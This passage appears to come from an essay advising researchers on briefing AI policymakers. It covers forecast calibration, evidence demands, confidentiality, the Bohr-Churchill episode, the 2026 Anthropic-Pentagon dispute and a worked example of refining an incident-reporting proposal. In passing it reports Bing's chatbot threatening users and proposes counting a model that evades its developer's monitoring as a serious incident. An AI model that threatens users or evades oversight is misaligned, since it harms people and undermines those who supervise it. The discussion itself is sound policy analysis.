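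The forecasters' main reason for the revision was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on progress inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to 1 gives about 1.7, the figure the forecasters use for the acceleration due to AI. But METR would not be surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3, and the same arithmetic turns that range into about 1.2 to 2.6, before allowing for doubt about the 80%. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the revision, the public version of METR's report omits the evidence for ruling out growth in computing power as the cause.

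The revisions suggest that the stated ranges were sometimes too narrow. Revising wasn't itself a misjudgment, since a good forecaster should change a forecast when evidence arrives. But less than three months before the revision, the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of such an acceleration by November at under 4%. Either something very surprising happened, the model was overconfident, or METR's estimate is too high.

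In practice, officials don't receive the updates. The AI Futures Project notes that Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, about six weeks before the revision. A staffer who wrote down a median that day would now have an outdated one. It would be safer to give the staffer a range, the date of the forecast and the evidence that would change it. Before November, a researcher could have said, "It could be 2028 or well into the 2030s, and sooner if AI starts to speed up the laboratories' own research."

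Lifland and colleagues also call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow frontier development if their forecast is right. That recommendation depends on two further premises, which they state. One is that companies are not on track to make such systems safe, and the other is that China could probably steal the method. A senator could accept the forecast and doubt either premise. Lifland and colleagues are open about being advocates, so this isn't stealth advocacy, but an adviser who passes on their forecast should keep it separate from their recommendation.

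### Ten claims, three of them false

Suppose an adviser makes ten claims to a committee over two years, calls them all certain, and three prove false. The staff will discover the problem quickly. If the truth about the claims comes out in random order, there is a 71% chance that at least one of the first three to be settled is false. After that, the staff learn very little from the word "certain" and can't tell which of the remaining claims to doubt.

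An adviser who gave each claim a 70% chance makes as many errors, but the staff have no reason to stop listening, because three in ten such claims are expected to be false.

Forecasters measure the difference with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are better. The certain adviser scores 0.30 and the 70% adviser scores 0.21. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time would score 0.25, which is better than the certain adviser's score.

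But an adviser can be calibrated without being useful. Suppose the committee gains 1 point by acting on a true claim and loses 3 by acting on a false one. It should then act only when a claim is more than 75% likely to be true. The table also includes a selective adviser, who assigns a 90% probability to five claims that all prove true and 40% to the other five, two of which prove true.

| Adviser | Brier score | Claims the committee acts on | Gain or loss |
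| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certain about all ten | 0.30 | 10 | −2 |
| 70% for each | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Selective | 0.125 | 5 | +5 |

An adviser who attaches 70% confidence to every claim keeps a committee out of trouble but doesn't help it act. The committee benefits mostly from knowing which claims are strong, and a researcher with technical expertise should be able to tell it.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

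The example assumes that officials find out who was right and remember it. Many researchers fear that an official will stop trusting them as soon as they admit any doubt, before anyone knows who was right.

Experiments on the public suggest that admitting uncertainty reduces trust only slightly if the researcher gives numbers. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Some saw only the figure, some saw it with a numerical range, and others read that it was uncertain and might be somewhat higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty in both formats. The numerical range reduced trust in the figure only slightly and hardly affected trust in its source, while the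 verbal warning reduced both more. "Between 10% and 25%" is therefore probably better than "there is considerable uncertainty".

Kerr and colleagues (2022) compared persuasive messages with balanced ones that set out risks, benefits and gaps in the evidence. British participants trusted the balanced message about Covid vaccines as much as the persuasive one, and trusted the balanced message about nuclear power more. People who started out neutral or sceptical were particularly likely to prefer the balanced messages, which is encouraging for researchers who have to brief opponents. However, the persuasive message about nuclear power increased support for nuclear power more than the balanced one did, even though readers trusted it less, so overclaiming may help a researcher who needs to win an immediate vote.

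A researcher who claims too much certainty may lose trust later. Batteux and colleagues (2022) showed 328 British adults a government statement about how well Covid vaccines worked, worded with either certainty or uncertainty, and then gave them conflicting information. Those who had read the certain version lost more trust in the government. But Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) found that confident advisers who proved inaccurate lost credibility only when people could easily check their record. When checking was impossible or cost money, people still followed the confident adviser, and they were less willing to pay to see a confident adviser's record.

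This is a problem for AI policy, where many claims take years to resolve and staff leave before they do. None of these experiments tested officials, who may be more used to ranges than the public is, or quicker to use a range to dismiss a conclusion they dislike. Still, the experiments give little reason to fear that a numerical range will ruin a researcher's credibility. The better reason to be calibrated is that officials will act on what they hear, and a law based on a false claim does harm even if nobody traces the claim to the adviser.

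### When caution becomes useless

Researchers can also claim too little certainty. When an official asks whether to fund a safety measure, a researcher might answer that the evidence is mixed and more work is needed. This is nearly always true, but it doesn't help the official decide.

Researchers often benefit from asking how sure the official needs to be. Suppose a measure costs £10 million and would prevent £200 million of harm if a danger is real. It is worth doing if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 5%. A researcher who can't say whether the chance is 20% or 60% can still honestly recommend the measure, because both figures are above 5%. If the measure cost £80 million, the break-even point would be 40%, and the researcher should admit that the evidence doesn't settle whether the measure is worth doing.

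Some people demand more evidence because they want delay. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used such demands to postpone regulation for years. The paper prints three anonymous quotations that are hard to tell apart and invites the reader to guess the subject of each. They come from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and a 2024 letter against California's SB 1047.

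They also argue that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a full account of why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are much easier to measure than others. There is no data on a disaster before it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew successfully nine times before it exploded. Much AI research also comes from companies that regulation would affect, or from academics with ties to them.

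Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers go about it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but Casper and colleagues think it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15, including registering large models, reporting incidents and outside risk assessments. They criticise Governor Newsom for demanding evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, but he later signed SB 53, which by their definition consists mostly of process rules and is much the kind of law they recommend.

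Each demand for evidence has to be judged against the evidence that already exists. Someone can argue in bad faith and still be right, so the history of such demands is less decisive than it looks. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, whereas in 2023 nobody had run a proper trial of whether language models help novices make weapons, so asking for one was not a delaying tactic. A better test of good faith is whether the person asking will say what result would change their mind and support a rule that would produce the evidence.

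Casper and colleagues may also underrate the burden of process rules. They call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" next to the dangers of AI, a confident claim made without much evidence. A commenter on *Propaganda or Science* doubted that governments would loosen temporary limits even if later tests were reassuring. Casper and colleagues answer a similar worry by saying that if reports lead to stricter rules, it will be because the information persuaded policymakers. That is a fair point, but policymakers can also misread information. A researcher who recommends a rule on thin evidence could partly address the commenter's doubt by proposing an expiry date for the rule, or a test result that would end it.

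### Putting predictions on record

When officials ask Segerie whether Anthropic's Mythos model is just hype, he concedes that the company is very good at marketing and that the model's abilities are somewhat overstated, then says that the underlying trend is real. Starting with the concession seems sensible. Kerr's experiments suggest that sceptical listeners place more trust in someone who admits the weak points, and an official who has heard the concession from Segerie is less likely to feel deceived when somebody else makes the same point.

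He also proposes that people who worry about AI publicly register their predictions in advance. If a prediction comes true, they can point to the record, and officials may listen more carefully next time. He thinks these people missed a chance to gain credibility this way when AI began to solve well-known open problems in mathematics. He would also track sceptics' predictions.

A register would help with the weakness in Amodei's testimony, but only if the entries are specific. Anthropic has since forecast powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, put the chance at about 6% but gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all. The author also wished Anthropic had defined the outcome more precisely and included milestones, so that others could check how the forecast was faring before the deadline.

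People who register predictions should also count the ones that fail. Before the 2025 laboratory trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of novices with language models would complete the core tasks, and 12% of those without. The actual figures were about 5% and 7%. If they had not written the forecasts down, each side could now say that it had expected this result. An adviser can do the same on a small scale by keeping a private list of claims made to officials, with the probability given for each and a date to check it. After 20 or 30 entries, the list should show whether the adviser's "90% likely" is reliable.

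## When does a researcher's openness do harm?

Many researchers would publish an adviser's list of claims because that would make it easier to check. Openness benefits them in research, where the first person to publish a result usually gets the credit and colleagues who see an early draft may catch a mistake before it spreads. Researchers can also think aloud with little risk, because nobody holds them to an idea they raised in a seminar and dropped a week later.

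Officials find it harder to drop an idea once outsiders have seen it. Suppose a department's draft would make companies report every large training run. The official who wrote it may only have wanted to see how such a rule would look, but once the draft is public, readers will assume the government means to adopt it. Companies will lobby against it, and if the department then changes it, critics will call the change a retreat. An official who expects this will stop showing drafts to anyone who might post them, so a researcher who posts one to get it checked may never be shown another.

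Todd Moss's short private memos avoid this problem, and they also let officials present a plan as their own, which makes it easier to defend. A senator can also change position more easily if few people heard the first one. Moss told the Horizon Institute for Public Service that the exchanges with Senator Corker over the development agency had to happen in private.

Moss warns that someone who ruins a relationship by being too public will have "lost that channel permanently". But he admits that he has both revealed things he should probably have kept quiet and kept things private that didn't need to be. Revealing too much is easier to notice because an angry official may call, while people don't complain about a useful memo they never saw. Experienced people may therefore become more discreet than they need to be.

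### What a researcher might reveal

| Information | How publishing it can do harm | What usually restricts it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A private conversation | The official stops speaking frankly | Terms agreed at the start, or custom |
| Draft policy | Opponents attack an option before the office has chosen it | The office's permission |
| A negotiating position | The other side learns the least the government would accept | Instructions to the negotiating team |
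| A company's secrets | Rivals copy them, and the company shares less with testers | Contracts and trade-secret law |
| Classified material | A hostile government learns what officials know, or how they know it | Clearance rules and criminal law |
| Hazardous technical detail | Someone uses it in an attack | Often only the researcher's judgment |

Unlike the other rows, the last row describes a harm that doesn't depend on anyone's trust. A researcher who finds a way around a model's safeguards can follow the software security practice of telling the developer privately and publishing after a fixed period, often 90 days. This works when the developer can repair the flaw, but not for a fact about a virus, which will be just as dangerous in 90 days.

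### Which rules apply

The rules about repeating conversations are mostly conventions. Under the Chatham House Rule, people may use what they hear at a meeting but may not reveal who said it, whom the speaker works for or who else attended. Newcomers sometimes break the rule without naming anyone. If only one person at a small meeting works on chip exports, "an export official told us" identifies that person to everyone who was there, and probably to the official's boss.

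Journalists often use "off the record" to mean that they won't publish the information at all, while some officials mean only that nobody should quote them. "On background" usually allows quoting someone without naming them. A researcher should therefore ask at the start, in ordinary words, what they may repeat and to whom.

Protecting classified material is a legal duty. An American security clearance makes someone eligible to see classified information, but they must also sign a non-disclosure agreement and need the particular information for their work, so two colleagues with the same clearance may not be free to discuss each other's projects. The duty continues after a leak, and a cleared researcher who reads a secret in a newspaper still can't confirm it.

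Many people with access to secrets must also submit their writing for review before they publish it, sometimes for the rest of their lives. The penalty for skipping this review can be severe even if the writing reveals no secrets. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he hadn't submitted, although the government didn't argue that the book contained classified information. A researcher considering a cleared job should read the agreement first and ask how long reviews take, because a paper may no longer be useful by the time a slow review ends.

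A researcher's confidential memo to a government agency may become public years later, so its author should be able to defend every line of it. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask an American federal agency for its records, which may include a researcher's emails to it. The agency can withhold classified material, trade secrets and many internal drafts. The act doesn't cover Congress. Many states have similar laws that apply to professors at public universities. British law also lets the government withhold material about policies it is still forming, unless the public interest in releasing it outweighs the public interest in withholding it.

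### Niels Bohr and the atomic bomb

The physicist Niels Bohr tried to work through confidential channels and still came under suspicion. He escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and joined the British team working on the atomic bomb. As Aaserud, then director of the Niels Bohr Archive, explains in *Niels Bohr’s mission for an ‘open world’*, Bohr proposed that Britain and the United States tell the Soviet Union, their wartime ally, about the bomb before they used it. Otherwise, he argued, they would destroy Soviet confidence and make it much harder to negotiate international control of atomic weapons.

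Bohr first took the idea to Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for the British side of the project, and Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington. Both were sympathetic but thought it was a bad time to support him officially. They agreed that he could speak to Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice who was close to President Roosevelt. Frankfurter had no formal clearance but already knew something about the bomb. He spoke to the president and then encouraged Bohr to tell Winston Churchill that Roosevelt wanted to discuss the postwar situation.

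When Bohr returned to Britain in April 1944, he received a letter from Peter Kapitza, a Soviet physicist and old colleague, inviting him to Moscow. Bohr wrote a polite refusal with the help of the British Secret Service. Henry Dale, the president of the Royal Society, was worried about Bohr's coming meeting with Churchill. He warned Lord Cherwell, Churchill's science adviser, that Bohr's vagueness and "inarticulate whisper" might prevent a very busy prime minister from understanding him.

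The meeting took place on 16 May, three weeks before the Normandy landings, and went as badly as Dale had feared. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1964 that Churchill and Cherwell bickered and Bohr could hardly talk. According to a blog post by johnw, *Bohr Keeps Trying. It Goes Down Anyway*, Bohr's son Aage recalled that Churchill lectured them "like schoolboys".

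Six days later Bohr tried to repair the damage with *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (Bohr, 1944). He admitted that he might not have given "the right impression" of his conversation in Washington. He praised the laboratories, compared the physicists favourably with alchemists and referred to "the problem of establishing an effective control". But he never mentioned the Soviet Union, so Churchill couldn't have learned from the letter what Bohr wanted him to do.

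Roosevelt received Bohr warmly on 26 August and promised to raise his ideas with Churchill. The two leaders met in September at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and initialled an agreement rejecting a suggestion "that the world should be informed" about the bomb (Atomic Archive, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*). In it, they also ordered "enquiries" into Bohr's activities and steps to make sure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Churchill told Cherwell that Bohr ought to be confined, or at least made to see that he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

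Oppenheimer explained that Bohr wanted someone with Roosevelt's authority to talk privately to Stalin, and wanted the world informed only if they could agree. A third version of Bohr's ideas soon reached Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science. After a meeting with Roosevelt and Cherwell on 22 September, Bush (1944) wrote in *Bush's Memo of Conference* that Bohr seemed to favour immediate disclosure, a threat against Germany and a peace maintained by Britain and America, which was close to the opposite of what Bohr wanted.

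Aaserud attributes the suspicion mainly to Bohr's contact with Kapitza and less to the conversation with Frankfurter. In his memo, Bush gave more weight to Frankfurter, because Roosevelt wanted to know how the judge had heard of the project. Bush thought Frankfurter had learned of it from somebody else. The next day Bush and General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, agreed that there was "little danger that Bohr would be indiscreet" about its real secrets, according to Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944). Their agreement came too late to undo the harm. Oppenheimer wrote that the suspicion ended Bohr's communication with the president, and Bohr never got to see the secretary of war.

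Bohr probably misjudged how to make his request. Anderson had already tried to interest Churchill in the future of atomic energy and got nowhere, so Bohr had reason to expect a short and unfriendly hearing. He could have brought a single page proposing exactly what the two leaders should tell the Soviet Union. Speaking to Frankfurter was easier to defend, since senior officials had agreed to it, but it made Roosevelt worry about security when he should have been thinking about Stalin.

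Churchill would probably have rejected Bohr's proposal even if Bohr had presented it perfectly. He still opposed telling the Soviets anything in July 1945, after the bomb had been tested. Graham Farmelo writes in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Churchill and the Bomb* that neither Churchill nor Roosevelt took Bohr's worries seriously. Roosevelt is harder to judge, because he encouraged Bohr in August 1944 and questioned his trustworthiness in September. On balance, Bohr explained himself badly, but this seems to have mattered less than the leaders' unwillingness to accept his proposal.

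There is little sign that Bohr was careless with secrets. When a Soviet physicist visited him in December 1945, he offered only "some atomic generalities", according to Physics World. The secrecy also protected less than Churchill and Roosevelt thought, because the Soviet government had known about the atomic bomb project almost from the beginning.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Stories about newcomers to AI policy who lose access by posting something private are mostly anecdotes. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is much better documented, but it involved the head of a large company rather than a newcomer.

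The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed, except for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. Judge Rita Lin describes what happened next in *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's head of policy testified that the private talks stayed "cordial and amicable", and the Pentagon's negotiator didn't dispute this. Both sides had also been stating their positions in public since January. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk unless it gave way within three days.

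Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the label, which the government had never applied to an American company before.

Judges disagree about whether speaking out caused the punishment. Lin thought it probably did, because the department's records cited the company's "hostile manner through the press", and in August she struck down one version of the label as unlawful retaliation. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel version by two votes to one. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and found that Anthropic's refusal was itself a reasonable ground for the label. The timing fits either view, because Hegseth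 made his threat before Amodei's February statement but after a long January essay in which Amodei called for limits on the same two uses.

Even if Lin is right about the cause, going public wasn't necessarily a misjudgment. Anthropic wanted to keep its two limits, and private talks hadn't secured them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic's stand also brought Claude a large number of new users.

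A leaked memo from the same week is closer to the error that practitioners describe. The Decoder reports that within hours of the announcements, Amodei sent more than 2,000 employees a 1,600-word memo that called a deal OpenAI had just made with the Pentagon "safety theater". The memo appeared in the press on 4 March. The next day, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for its tone and wrote that it didn't reflect his "careful or considered views". Axios reports that the leak jeopardised the continuing negotiations. It can't have caused the supply-chain label, because Hegseth had announced that on 27 February and signed letters dated 3 March.

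Sharing a first reaction with colleagues is normal in research, where the worst result is usually an embarrassing correction. Doing so during a negotiation is much riskier, and the risk grows quickly with the number of readers. If a memo went to 2,000 employees and each independently had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 86%.

### The case for openness

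Secrecy also keeps people from correcting mistakes. Bush and his colleague James Conant were disturbed to find that Roosevelt had discussed postwar atomic policy with Churchill without first consulting the secretary of war. According to the notes to *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, Churchill's covering letter for the Hyde Park agreement, the responsible American officials also had no authenticated copy of the agreement after Roosevelt's death and had to ask Britain for one. Few people could read both Bohr's memorandum and the agreement, so few could have pointed out that the agreement rejected something Bohr hadn't proposed.

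The same is true of claims about AI. The blogger who checked the evidence on biological weapons in 2023 could follow citations to published work, but not to Anthropic's private data.

Openness also lets the public hold an agency to account. ABC News compares AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls and shares the results. Now that the American AI testing centre has stopped publishing its research, voters can't tell whether it has found no serious problems or has found some and not disclosed them. Much of what they know about the White House's informal supervision of the centre comes from two former officials, whose anonymity let them share the facts while protecting staff still working there.

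Officials can also use secrecy rules against critics. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* recounts how Groves looked for ways to act against the physicist Leo Szilard, who was then circulating a petition about the bomb. Groves wrote to Cherwell about a meeting Cherwell had had with Szilard. A researcher who is told that something is confidential should therefore ask what harm releasing it would do, because embarrassment to the office is a weaker reason for secrecy than danger to a source.

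Whistleblowing is the clearest case for breaking a confidence, and the law partly protects it. One US law protects federal employees who report lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a substantial danger to public health or safety. If the information is classified, they are protected only when they report it to approved recipients, such as an agency's inspector general. This law mostly doesn't cover congressional staff or think tank researchers. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of AI developers who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. Another federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected legal violation. None of these laws gives general permission to post documents online, so a potential whistleblower should talk to a lawyer first.

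Transformer argued in 2026 that AI safety work had been too insular, confined for years to researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach. Some of this insularity was deliberate, because people feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. Transformer accepted that the fear had some basis, since a 2014 bestseller on the danger partly motivated OpenAI's founding. But it argued that the silence left a gap that industry lobbyists and populist politicians have filled.

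Some insiders agree. About two years earlier, 17 prominent AI safety experts answered a survey about the community's biggest mistakes, and insularity was one of their main complaints. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in the survey that outsiders find it hard to know how far to trust the community's stated motives, because acting on them tends to produce the same results as deliberately seeking power.

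Anton Leicht, who doubts that a popular movement would help, replies that it might adopt everyone's complaints about AI and drop extinction risk. He also fears it would waste the credibility experts still have. Neither side can test its view, since nobody knows which laws would have passed if the movement had been more open. An example from the 1940s supports some of Leicht's caution. British physicists declared that they would defy enforced secrecy if the government ignored them, but Time magazine wrote that they and their American colleagues were "lost when they faced the political questions" of what to do and how.

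The criticism that researchers are insular is persuasive when it concerns openness about their own aims. An advocacy group can name its funders, publish its requests, debate its critics and recruit people who have never met an AI researcher without repeating anything a staffer said in private. Keeping an official's confidence is no reason for the group to hide what it wants, and leaving a risk unnamed in a public document does not protect a source.

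Bohr eventually made much the same distinction. Five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, *The Times* published an article by Bohr setting out his views without revealing his meetings with Churchill and Roosevelt. He did not describe those efforts until his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950), where he explained that he had been reluctant to join the public debate while negotiations might still succeed. Oppenheimer adds that even Bohr, who wanted a world without military secrets, thought people needed some privacy because "we have to make mistakes and correct them as we learn better".

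### Whether to publish notes of a meeting

Suppose a researcher at a think tank meets a Commerce Department official, and they set no terms for sharing what is said. The official says the department will probably drop outside testing from a draft rule because one company has complained, and asks what the researcher thinks. The researcher leaves with two pages of notes and believes dropping the tests would be a serious mistake.

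The researcher can probably publish the notes legally, since nothing in them is classified and nobody signed anything. But the official almost certainly assumed the conversation was private, so the decision depends on what publication would achieve and what harm it would do. Suppose keeping the tests is worth 100 points, and the contact with this official is worth another 10 over the next few years.

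| Choice | Gain in the chance of keeping the tests | Chance of losing the contact | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish the notes | 5 percentage points | 60% | 5 − 6 = −1 |
| Publish a general argument for outside tests | 3 points | 5% | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 |
| Send the official a private memo | 2 points | 0% | 2 |

The researcher can write both the memo and the article, for a total of 4.5 if their effects add up. Publishing the notes would be better only if it raised the chance of keeping the tests by more than 10.5 points. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the harm to the official, who could lose their job, and to other researchers, whom the department might stop meeting. But they show why publishing the notes is a poor choice here, since most of the benefit comes from the argument for testing, which the researcher can make without mentioning the meeting.

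The answer changes if the official reveals that the department has test results showing a serious danger and plans to bury them. The public has a strong claim to know that, and a general article can't replace it. The researcher should get legal advice quickly, then go to the inspector general or a congressional committee, either of which can press for the results. If that leads to no action and the danger is urgent, going to a journalist may be justified, even though it will end the relationship with the official.

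In the ordinary case, the researcher still has to be careful about timing. If only a few people know that the testing clause is at risk, an article defending that clause the next morning would expose the official almost as surely as the notes would. The researcher could ask the official, "May I write that the department is reconsidering this?" Some officials will say yes because they want outside support against the company. If this one says no, the researcher can make the general case for outside testing now and save the arguments about the clause for the public comment period.

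## How can these errors be caught early?

An official whose private remarks appear online will probably complain, but most other errors bring no complaint. A researcher who asks the wrong office for the wrong thing usually gets a friendly half-hour meeting and a thank-you email, and so has little reason to change their approach.

### Why a bad meeting feels like a good one

Researchers are used to blunt criticism from referees. In Washington, policy professionals advise newcomers to be diplomatic, because abrasive people tend to do badly there. Newcomers therefore hear little criticism themselves. They also can't rely on results to find their mistakes, since results can take years to arrive and most proposals fail anyway.

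Like Akash in Washington, a ControlAI adviser who briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians learned not to rely on their politeness. The adviser pays more attention to actions, such as an introduction to a colleague, a public statement of support or an offer to sponsor an event in Parliament.

These actions are informative because they take up the official's time or put their reputation at risk. Suppose one office in five is seriously interested in a proposal. If all the interested offices and 95% of the others thank the researcher, a thank-you raises the chance of serious interest only from 20% to 21%. If 40% of the interested offices and 5% of the others offer an introduction, an offer raises the chance to 67%, and the lack of one lowers it to 14%. Following up can still be worthwhile then, because interested people are often busy. The adviser kept writing to parliamentarians who hadn't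 replied, and some were grateful for the reminder.

Officials can only signal interest if they are asked to do something. ControlAI asks them for a public statement, and the adviser tries to end each meeting by asking which of their colleagues might be interested. A researcher who spends the half-hour explaining AI and then leaves can't tell whether the official was interested or just polite.

Researchers can also misjudge their own performance. In *Assessment by Audiences Shows Little Effect of Science Communication Training*, Rubega, Burgio and colleagues (2020) tested a semester-long course at the University of Connecticut. Before and after the course, they filmed 29 trainees and 29 similar people who didn't take it explaining how science works in up to three minutes. Undergraduates rated the videos on a seven-point scale, and trainees in two of the three years also rated their own skills.

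| | Trainees' median rating of themselves | Audience's median rating of them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clarity | 5.60 | 4.76 |
| Engagement | 5.37 | 3.40 |
| Credibility | 5.95 | 4.30 |

The comparison is rough because the trainees rated their skills in general, while viewers rated one short video. Viewers also disagreed widely about the same speaker, so a single listener's reaction, good or bad, is weak evidence.

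### One proposal, checked six times

Practitioners recommend several checks that don't depend on how a meeting felt. Suppose a researcher at a Washington think tank has outlined a 40-page paper that makes this recommendation:

> Congress should create a National AI Incident Board. Anyone who develops or deploys an AI system should report every serious incident to the board within 24 hours, and the board should publish every report.

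The researcher could begin with a list by Michael Aird, which Shaikh passes on in his career advice, of six ways a research project can fail:

1. It is inaccurate.
2. It is unclear.
3. It is irrelevant to any important topic.
4. It is irrelevant to any important decision.
5. The people making the decision find it hard to use.
6. They never see it.

The outline fails on the fourth point because it recommends action by Congress without identifying a decision Congress is about to make. The researcher looks for one and finds that a Senate committee will rewrite an AI bill in ten weeks. A long paper would probably fail on the fifth point too. Shaikh describes a defence researcher whose Pentagon sponsor found an assessment useful but hard to read. After a graphic designer helped with a second version, Pentagon and congressional staff began sharing it widely. Aird's list is most useful at the outline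 stage, before the researcher has spent months on the paper.

Next, the researcher writes the one-page version before the full paper and finds that the outline uses "serious incident" inconsistently. In one part it means that somebody was hurt, in another it includes the theft of a model, and in a third it includes a model that evaded its developer's monitoring without hurting anyone. The inconsistency could go unnoticed in a long paper, but the one-page version needs a single definition, so the researcher writes one that lists all three kinds of incident.

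The researcher then asks who would object. The MIT Communication Lab advises scientists who visit Congress to find out who will oppose a proposal and what they will say, and to tell the staffer. A dentist with a booking chatbot would object because the draft covers anyone who deploys AI. Company lawyers would worry that published reports could help people sue. Security engineers would correctly point out that publishing a flaw before anyone has fixed it helps attackers. The researcher therefore limits the duty to developers of the largest models and makes individual reports confidential. Consumer groups will dislike the secrecy, so the new draft also requires a public summary each year.

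People can only anticipate the objections of those they understand, so Todd Moss tests ideas on insiders before publishing them. The researcher privately shows the page to a committee staffer and an official at the Commerce Department's testing centre. The staffer says the majority party won't create a new board. The official says the centre could receive the reports instead, but 24 hours is too short for a company to find out what happened. The researcher changes the deadline to 72 hours, which companies will already have to meet in New York.

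The official also suggests leaving out incidents that hurt nobody, because they would be harder to explain to Congress. The researcher keeps them, since they may be the only early warning that developers are losing control of their models.

Shaikh, who also works as a freelance editor, sees a huge difference between papers that had one or two polite reviewers and papers that three or more experts examined line by line. He says many researchers ask for comments and then object if the comments would require a lot more work. A researcher will find it easier to accept such comments when the draft is a single page.

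Pairing a technical person with someone who knows the institutions catches other faults. The researcher's colleague, a former committee lawyer, notices that people could request the reports under the Freedom of Information Act, so the promise of confidentiality needs its own clause, and that the bill gives the testing centre a new duty but no money. She also worries that companies will claim the national rule replaces stricter state laws, and adds a sentence to prevent this. But her tidier draft refers to "incidents that cause harm", which excludes near misses again, and only the researcher notices.

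The last check is a rehearsal with a former staffer. The MIT Communication Lab warns that a congressional meeting typically lasts 15 to 30 minutes, may take place in a hallway and should begin with the ask. In the rehearsal, the researcher spends nine minutes on how models work and doesn't reach the ask until the twelfth minute. They also say that reporting "will prevent" disasters, and invent a figure when asked how many incidents happen each year. Worst of all, they support the 72-hour deadline by repeating what the official at the testing centre said in private. The written checks could not have caught these mistakes, because the researcher made them only when speaking.

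ControlAI's adviser uses meetings with parliamentary staff in a similar way. Staff ask more questions than their bosses do and often say plainly what they didn't understand. The adviser keeps about 80% of the pitch the same from one meeting to the next and experiments with the rest.

After the rehearsal, the researcher opens with this:

> Before the committee rewrites the AI bill next month, will the senator propose a clause requiring developers of the largest models to report serious incidents to the Commerce Department's testing centre within 72 hours?

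The attached page defines the three kinds of incident, protects the individual reports, requires the yearly summary and leaves state laws in place. A separate request to the appropriations subcommittee is for money to hire people to read the reports. The staffer can now answer yes, no or "not that committee", and the researcher can learn from any of these answers.

The checks have also removed much of the proposal. Someone who thought its main purpose was to let the public read every report could fairly say that the checks ruined it. Most of them remove things, and none of them tests whether what remains is worth having, so the researcher should compare the final version with the original purpose before sending it. Here the purpose was to let the government see warning signs early, and the final version still does that.

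### Learning from inside government

Practitioners also recommend working in government for a time. This can teach a researcher which questions to ask about later drafts, though it won't correct a current one in time for a vote. Morris and Tofts (2025), in *Stepping Up*, evaluated a scheme run by UK Research and Innovation, a public research funder, which placed 47 academics in government departments and similar bodies. The fellows reported more confidence and a better understanding of how policy is made, and their hosts valued the extra analysis and the links to universities.

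The evaluation also shows that a placement can easily go wrong at the start. Many fellows expected to produce journal articles. Hosts often wanted analysis immediately and hadn't allowed time for fellows to get security clearance and learn how the department worked. Nearly three quarters of the fellows needed extensions because they had started late. One host thought a year was too short because fellows were "only getting started".

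Most fellows in central government worked with analysts, who are usually in a different part of the department from the officials who design policy. A fellow can spend a year with the analysts and learn a lot about how government checks evidence, but much less about how a minister chooses between options. A researcher who wants to learn how ministers choose should ask which team a placement is in before accepting it.

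The evidence for these benefits comes mostly from the people who took part. Morris and Tofts held focus groups with 32 of the fellows and 21 hosts, along with interviews and surveys, but had no comparison group. They also compared what three fellows said in the focus groups with what they wrote in formal reports to the funder. In the focus groups, the fellows called their impact ambiguous and often too early to judge, but their reports were much more definite. Several fellows acknowledged tailoring their accounts to what the funder expected. A comparison of three people is too small to generalise from.

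An evaluation of the scheme's first cohort has similar limits. For *Understanding the dynamics of research policy fellowships*, Benson-Egglenton and Flinders (2025) interviewed 18 fellows and ten hosts. They concluded that the pilot had "worked" in terms of its main aims, but thought that problems in the wider system might limit its long-term effects.

### What a supervisor can do

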